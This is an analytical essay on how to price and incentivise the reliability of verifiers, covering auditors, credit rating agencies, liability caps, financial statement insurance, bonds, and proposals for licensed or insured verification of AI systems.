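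An institute can fail a comparison because it states the uncertainty of its result. Suppose an institute reports 10.003 volts, give or take 0.002, and the reference value is 10.000, give or take 0.001. If the two are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.002² + 0.001²), or about 0.0022 volts. The actual difference is 0.003 volts, so the institute has probably made an error or claimed too much precision. Accreditation bodies have no comparable figure when they evaluate one another.

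Institutes can share errors, for example if one takes its standard from another. The organisers of a comparison therefore usually leave such dependent results out of the reference value. Institutes are also less likely to share an error if they use different physical methods. The physicist Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge in the 1910s was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure would have made the same error. X-ray measurements, which did not depend on the viscosity of air, helped to expose it.

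Comparison alone can reveal that two standards have diverged, but not which one changed. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. When scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies around 1990, many of the copies had become about 50 micrograms heavier relative to it over a century. The weighings could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it.

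The kilogram is now defined by the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Institutes can realise this definition in two very different ways, by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force or by counting the atoms in a sphere of silicon. An institute can therefore check its kilogram against a physical constant as well as against other institutes' kilograms. But the first results after the redefinition did not agree closely enough for each institute to rely on its own, so since 2021 they have used a consensus value, which they revise after new comparisons.

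## Putting a price on a verifier's reliability

People who lose money when a verifier misses a fault have a reason to estimate how reliable it is, even if nobody has measured it. What they pay for one verifier over another, or charge to insure its verdicts, reflects that estimate. If more reliable verifiers could earn more, verifiers would also have a reason to improve.

### What a lower miss rate is worth

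Suppose an investor would lose $500 million if a company's accounts contained a serious fault that nobody caught. There is a 2% chance of such a fault, and the auditor misses 30% of them. The investor's expected loss is

0.02 × 0.30 × $500 million = $3 million.

With an auditor who misses 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, so this investor should be willing to pay up to $2 million more for the better auditor. In general, the better verifier is worth up to

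*b*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)*L*

more, where *b* is the base rate, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *L* is the loss from a missed fault.

False alarms can cancel this advantage. Suppose a false alarm makes the investor abandon a sound purchase that would have earned $20 million. If the better auditor's false-alarm rate is ten percentage points higher, the extra false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.10 × $20 million, or $1.96 million.

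Inferring a miss rate from a price is harder, because the price depends on the miss rate multiplied by the base rate of faults. An insurer that expects to pay out $1 million on a policy against missed faults might be assuming a 2% base rate and a 10% miss rate, or a 1% base rate and a 20% miss rate. An investor deciding about one company needs only the product of the two rates, but someone comparing two auditors would need quotes for the same company with each auditor.

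The calculation also assumes that whoever pays the verifier bears the loss. A payer who would bear only a tenth of the $500 million would value the better auditor at $200,000 more than the worse one. A payer who profits from a clean opinion may prefer the worse auditor.

### Why a good name is not enough

DeAngelo expected the fear of losing clients to keep large audit firms candid. In *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012), the law professor Jonathan Barnett explains why customers nevertheless tolerate certifiers' lapses. A new certifier needs years to build a reputation, and customers who switch to it have to learn what its certificates mean and risk getting a worse certifier. Managers also have reason to stay with a famous certifier, since nobody will blame them for choosing it.

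An established certifier can therefore cut its effort until its customers are almost ready to leave. In the example above, each percentage point added to the miss rate costs the investor $100,000. If switching auditors would cost $1 million, the auditor could let its miss rate rise from 10% to 20% before the investor had a reason to switch. The rate could rise further if the investor didn't notice.

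A single lapse seldom destroys a certifier's reputation, because outsiders can't easily tell carelessness from an honest mistake or a client's lies. This weakens an argument made by credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. They have replied that no certifier would risk its whole reputation to save a little effort. Jonathan Barnett points out that no new firm joined the largest auditors after Enron, or the leading rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, although both groups were fiercely criticised. Regulations that rely on recognised agencies may also have kept newcomers out of the ratings market. Customers will punish a bad enough failure, as Arthur Andersen's clients did by leaving after Enron, but Barnett's argument is about smaller failures.

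More competition might not make certifiers more reliable. A certifier protects its reputation because it can charge more than its costs on the strength of it, and competition that lowers prices weakens that incentive. Barnett is more hopeful about certifiers that are nonprofits, partnerships or owned by their members, because their managers gain less by cutting corners. Such certifiers appear to fail less often, though he does not claim to have shown that ownership is the reason. Nearly all the leading certifiers in finance had abandoned these forms of ownership in the years before the financial crisis.

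### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies used to earn their money by selling subscriptions to investors. In the 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, partly because cheap photocopying let investors read the ratings without subscribing. The agencies were then paid by issuers, who wanted favourable ratings.

*Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece by the AI policy researcher Scholl, describes how banks shopped for credit ratings. They packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Banks shopped for ratings even though they bore part of the loss on these packages.

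Shopping for ratings can make a market's miss rate much higher than any single agency's. Suppose three agencies each recognise 80% of the packages that do not deserve AAA, and make their errors independently. A bank that asks all three and publishes only the best rating will get AAA for 1 − 0.8³ of the undeserving packages, or 49%. If it had to publish the worst rating, the figure would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The agencies are equally skilled in both cases, but in the first the bank chooses which rating investors see.

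### Making verifiers pay for their misses

Courts can make a verifier compensate the people who relied on it. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for every miss, however careful it was. The liability rule affects which verifier is cheaper. The table shows two auditors bidding for the same company, with the same 2% base rate and $500 million loss as before. A court would consider both auditors' methods reasonable.

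| | Quick auditor | Thorough auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $1 million | $2 million |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| Expected loss from misses | $3 million | $1 million |
| Lowest fee under negligence | $1 million | $2 million |
| Lowest fee under strict liability | $4 million | $3 million |

Strict liability makes the thorough auditor cheaper than the quick one, because the quick one has to charge for the losses it expects to cause. A client could then choose well on price alone, without knowing either auditor's miss rate. Strict liability also spares the court an expensive argument about how much care was enough.

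Few auditors could pay $500 million, however, so the leading proposals limit what they would owe. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, suggested that auditors should owe a percentage of whatever the company pays to defrauded investors, and that each auditor should agree the percentage with its client and publish it. John Coffee, another law professor, proposed a limit based on the auditor's income from the client, such as ten times the highest annual revenue it had recently received. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, compares the two. He cites an average audit fee of $1.3 million at the time, which would put Coffee's limit at $13 million. If the company has to pay investors the full $500 million, the rules give the auditor very different reasons to improve:

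| Rule | Auditor owes for a missed fault | What the auditor gains by cutting its miss rate from 30% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | $500 million | $2 million |
| 5% of the company's payment | $25 million | $100,000 |
| Ten times the audit fee | $13 million | $52,000 |

The thorough audit costs $1 million more than the quick one, so the auditor would be better off doing the quick one under either limit. The limits keep auditors in business by removing at least 95% of the incentive to be thorough.

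Partnoy defends a percentage because the auditor's payment then grows with the harm. He complains that under Coffee's rule an auditor would owe the same amount whether a fraud did $100 of damage or $100 million. This criticism is unfair if the rule only sets a ceiling, which is how Partnoy describes it at the start of the article. But he is right that under Coffee's rule an auditor who charged a suspicious client more would also raise its own liability, making the risk harder to price.

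Coffee doubted that auditors and clients would agree on a high percentage, because the four firms that dominate the market might not compete to accept more liability, and dishonest managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake. Partnoy wants the law to set a minimum percentage because of the second objection. Coffee also feared that a percentage would bankrupt auditors, since 10% of a $50 billion fall in a company's value is $5 billion. Partnoy replies that companies pay investors far less than the fall in value. Settlements averaged $14.7 million in 2001 and $24.3 million in 2002, and 5% of the largest, Cendant's $3.5 billion, would have been $175 million. Auditors would probably survive, but mainly because they would owe a small share of a payment that covers only part of the loss.

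Verifiers can also respond to liability by refusing to work. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the documents for new securities. Moody's and Standard & Poor's told issuers not to quote their ratings. Securities backed by pools of loans could not go on sale without a rating in those documents, so sales stopped for a time and the SEC waived the requirement. Jonathan Barnett concludes that customers would not pay for as much accuracy as the law demanded. The agencies may also have expected the SEC to give way, since the market could not legally operate without their ratings. Barnett cites a 1995 case in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stated the danger more clearly. It declined to make the societies that inspect ships liable for negligence, partly because they might then refuse to inspect the ships that most needed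 it.

### Letting the insurer hire the auditor

Liability has another weakness if the client sets the auditor's fee. Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, observes that managers who gain enough from inflated accounts can pay the auditor enough to cover its legal risk. His solution is for companies to stop hiring auditors and buy financial statement insurance, which would compensate investors for losses caused by misstatements:

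1. Before the financial year, a reviewer working for the insurer assesses the company, and the insurer offers an amount of cover and a premium.
2. Shareholders vote on the offer, and the company publishes both figures.
3. An auditor examines the accounts. The insurer pays the auditor, and either selects it or lets the company choose from an approved list. A clean opinion brings the policy into force. Otherwise the insurer withdraws or renegotiates.
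4. If a misstatement comes to light and the share price falls, lawyers for the shareholders file a claim with a judicial body that the company and the insurer chose in advance. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

The auditor would then work for someone who loses money when it misses a fault. After one bad failure, it could lose every client that the insurer sends it. Investors could also use the published figures to distinguish between companies that now all receive the same clean opinion. *Financial Statements Insurance*, a later paper on the scheme, predicts that if two companies buy the same cover, investors will trust the accounts of the one with the lower premium. Cunningham (2004) explains in *Choosing Gatekeepers* that auditors' existing malpractice insurance gives no such signal, because one policy covers all of an auditor's work and its price does not depend on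 each client's risks.

Cunningham recommends trying the scheme as an option that shareholders can approve, with ordinary audits remaining the default. The scheme was still a proposal in 2014, when The Economist called it "the most elegant solution" to the problem of auditors' incentives (excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform*, 2014).

How well this insurance works depends on how much cover companies buy. Ronen expects them to want cover equal to shareholders' expected loss, and says the insurance industry could afford this. In the running example, the expected loss before any audit is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. If the fault is there and the auditor misses it, shareholders lose $500 million but the policy pays only $10 million. Cutting the auditor's miss rate from 30% to 10% would save the insurer only $40,000 on average, so it would have no reason to pay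 another $1 million for a thorough audit. Companies might buy more cover to impress investors, as Ronen also predicts, but insurers would then need much more capital than he assumes.

The insurer's interests can also diverge from the shareholders' once it has sold a policy. If this year's auditor discovers that last year's accounts were wrong, correcting them would trigger a claim on last year's policy, so an insurer that covered both years would be better off if the error stayed hidden. Fear of a larger claim later might persuade it to expose the error, since frauds tend to grow. Requiring companies to change insurers every few years would help more, because a new insurer has a strong incentive to expose old errors before it takes on the risk.

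### Bonds and weighted votes

A verifier can also deposit money in advance as a bond, which it forfeits if someone proves that it missed a fault. Unlike damages from a lawsuit, the bond can be collected even if the verifier goes bankrupt, but it has to be very large if faults are rare. Faults occur in 2% of audits, and the quick auditor misses an extra 20% of them, so its carelessness causes an extra miss in 0.4% of audits. It saves $1 million per audit, so the bond has to be at least $1 million / 0.004 = $250 million to remove the gain from carelessness, or $500 million if only half of all misses are discovered.

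With a $250 million bond and a 10% miss rate, even an honest, thorough auditor would forfeit an average of $500,000 per audit, which it would have to add to its fee. Small firms could not raise the deposit, just as Strulovici's monitors could not go on earning ever larger rewards. Planting faults would reduce the bond needed. If a tester planted one in every tenth case, the quick auditor would miss a planted fault in an additional 2% of cases compared with the thorough one, and a $50 million bond would be enough. This would be difficult in company audits, because false sales are hard to plant, but easier for verifiers of software or AI systems.

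Some designs for online markets already include bonds of this kind. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) mentions protocols in which challengers stake money to expose an error and a verifier that got the case wrong loses its stake, though someone still has to decide who was wrong. The paper's own proposal, from the firm Evolutionairy AI, is for AI agents that buy goods, write code or move money for people, and it relies mainly on each verifier's record. Before a payment becomes final, a panel of verifiers judges whether the agent did what it was asked. The panel might include programs that check fixed rules, AI judges and people.

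Each verifier states which evidence it used. The weakest kind is the agent's own account, followed by receipts from outside systems and then mathematical proof. The parties to the deal agree beforehand on a minimum standard of evidence. A verifier that relied on anything weaker gets no vote, and each of the others votes with a weight *W* that reflects its record.

The specification does not say how to calculate *W*, and the choice can decide the outcome. Suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree with the first and *W* is each verifier's accuracy, the two win by 1.2 to 0.9. Yet the first verifier is right in 80% of such disagreements, if faulty and sound work are equally common and each verifier is equally accurate on both. Weighting each verifier by the logarithm of its odds of being right,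 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), correctly favors the first verifier, by 2.2 to 0.8.

Either formula needs the verifiers' true accuracy. RAILS would keep a record of what each verifier has approved and which cases someone disputed. If a verifier passes bad work and nobody complains, the miss may be recorded as a success. The system guarantees only that no significant payment rests on evidence below the agreed standard, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that it does not guarantee correct verdicts. The riskiest deals also require full collateral and a human arbiter, but the party responsible for the job posts that collateral, and a careless verifier risks only its future influence.

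### Licensed verifiers and insured AI

Scholl recounts the history of credit ratings because he fears that AI policy will repeat it. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic proposed that governments license private regulators of AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted a similar plan. As Scholl describes Freedman's plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. A developer that chooses to join must be certified by one of them and in return gets some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to secure those outcomes can lose its licence.

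Freedman hopes this will keep technical findings apart from politics. Scholl expects developers to pick whichever licensed verifier is quickest and cheapest, and he doubts that distant penalties will prevent it. The accountants of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined just $745,000. He adds that customers may not demand strict verifiers either. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire code because their own building could burn, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it.

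The protection from lawsuits strengthens his objection. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $10 million, and a certificate would halve that cost. The certificate is then worth $5 million to the developer even if the verifier did no work. The developer also has less reason to pay for an accurate verifier, because it would bear only half of the loss from a missed fault. Hadfield and Clark's version at least lets the private regulator penalise a developer, whereas Scholl says that under Freedman's version the regulator's only sanction is to turn away its own customer.

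Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl replies that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better at measuring safety. But verifiers could still compete if they were rewarded for accuracy. In Gujarat, researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them more for accurate readings. A licensing body could likewise give more work to the verifiers that find the most planted faults, if it could run such tests well.

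Insurers might demand audits without any new law. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects business-interruption insurers to require independent evaluations before they cover companies that depend heavily on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He expects insurers of AI developers to do the same. This is a forecast, and Brundage's institute promotes such audits and receives funding from the AI Underwriting Company.

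An insurer will pay for an audit only if it expects the audit to save more than it costs. On a policy with a $50 million limit and a 2% chance of a full claim, even a perfect audit would reduce expected claims by at most $1 million, which is about the lowest cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. The audit is easier to justify if the insurer covers 100 companies that all use the same AI model, because one audit then protects 100 policies. But a single fault in that model could produce 100 claims at once, totaling $5 billion.

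### Losses larger than anyone can pay

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI system has a fault that would cause $100 billion of damage, and the verifier misses 30% of such faults. The expected loss is

0.0001 × 0.30 × $100 billion = $3 million,

exactly as in the first example. Cutting the miss rate to 10% would again be worth $2 million to everyone at risk. But a developer or insurer that can pay only $1 billion before it goes bankrupt will count only $1 billion of the damage. For that payer the expected loss is $30,000, and the better verifier is worth $20,000 more. If the better verifier costs $100,000 more, the payer will choose the worse one, although the public would gain 20 times as much as the extra cost.

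Strict liability does not solve this, since nobody can collect $100 billion from a company that has $1 billion. A bond large enough to cover the loss would put most verifiers out of business. Insurers can share the risk among themselves, and Ronen suggests that the insurers in his proposal could buy options that pay out when a misstatement brings down a client's share price. Both methods pass the loss to someone else, who must also be able to pay it. A government could promise to cover what private insurers cannot, but the insurers would then still choose verifiers as if their own share were the whole loss. To correct the price, the government would have to charge a premium for the part it covers, based on its own estimate of each verifier's miss rate.

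### Who checks the insurer?

In Ronen's scheme, the insurer decides which auditors are good enough, replacing the overseer at the end of the chain. Unlike the PCAOB, the insurer has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to judge auditors accurately. But its judgements would also need checking.

An insurer's claims record is a good check on its estimate of how often auditors miss faults, provided losses are fairly common. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 companies, 2% of them with faulty accounts, and every missed fault leads to a claim within the year. If it believes that its auditors miss 10% of faults, it should expect ten claims. If they miss 30%, it will receive about 30, far too many to attribute to chance unless one shock exposed many frauds together. Competing insurers could make the same comparison, and so could the public if insurers published their expected and actual claims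 for each auditor. Some misses would never lead to a claim, and an insurer could improve its figures by disputing valid claims, so it would also have to publish the claims it refused.

When disasters are rare, an insurer's claims record is almost useless for checking whether it judged the risk or its verifiers correctly. If an insurer covers 50 AI systems for ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic fault, and verifiers miss 30% of these faults, it has a 98.5% chance of receiving no claims. If the faults are ten times as common as the insurer thinks, the chance is still 86%.

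An insurer's solvency is even weaker evidence. An insurer can stay solvent because it chose good auditors, because it charged too much, or because the disaster it underestimated has not happened yet. Cunningham considers insurers' solvency a major challenge for financial statement insurance, and would let only insurers with enough capacity to pay claims take part. A regulator can check that an insurer has $1 billion in reserve, but it needs its own estimate of how often the insurer's auditors miss a fault to know whether that is enough.
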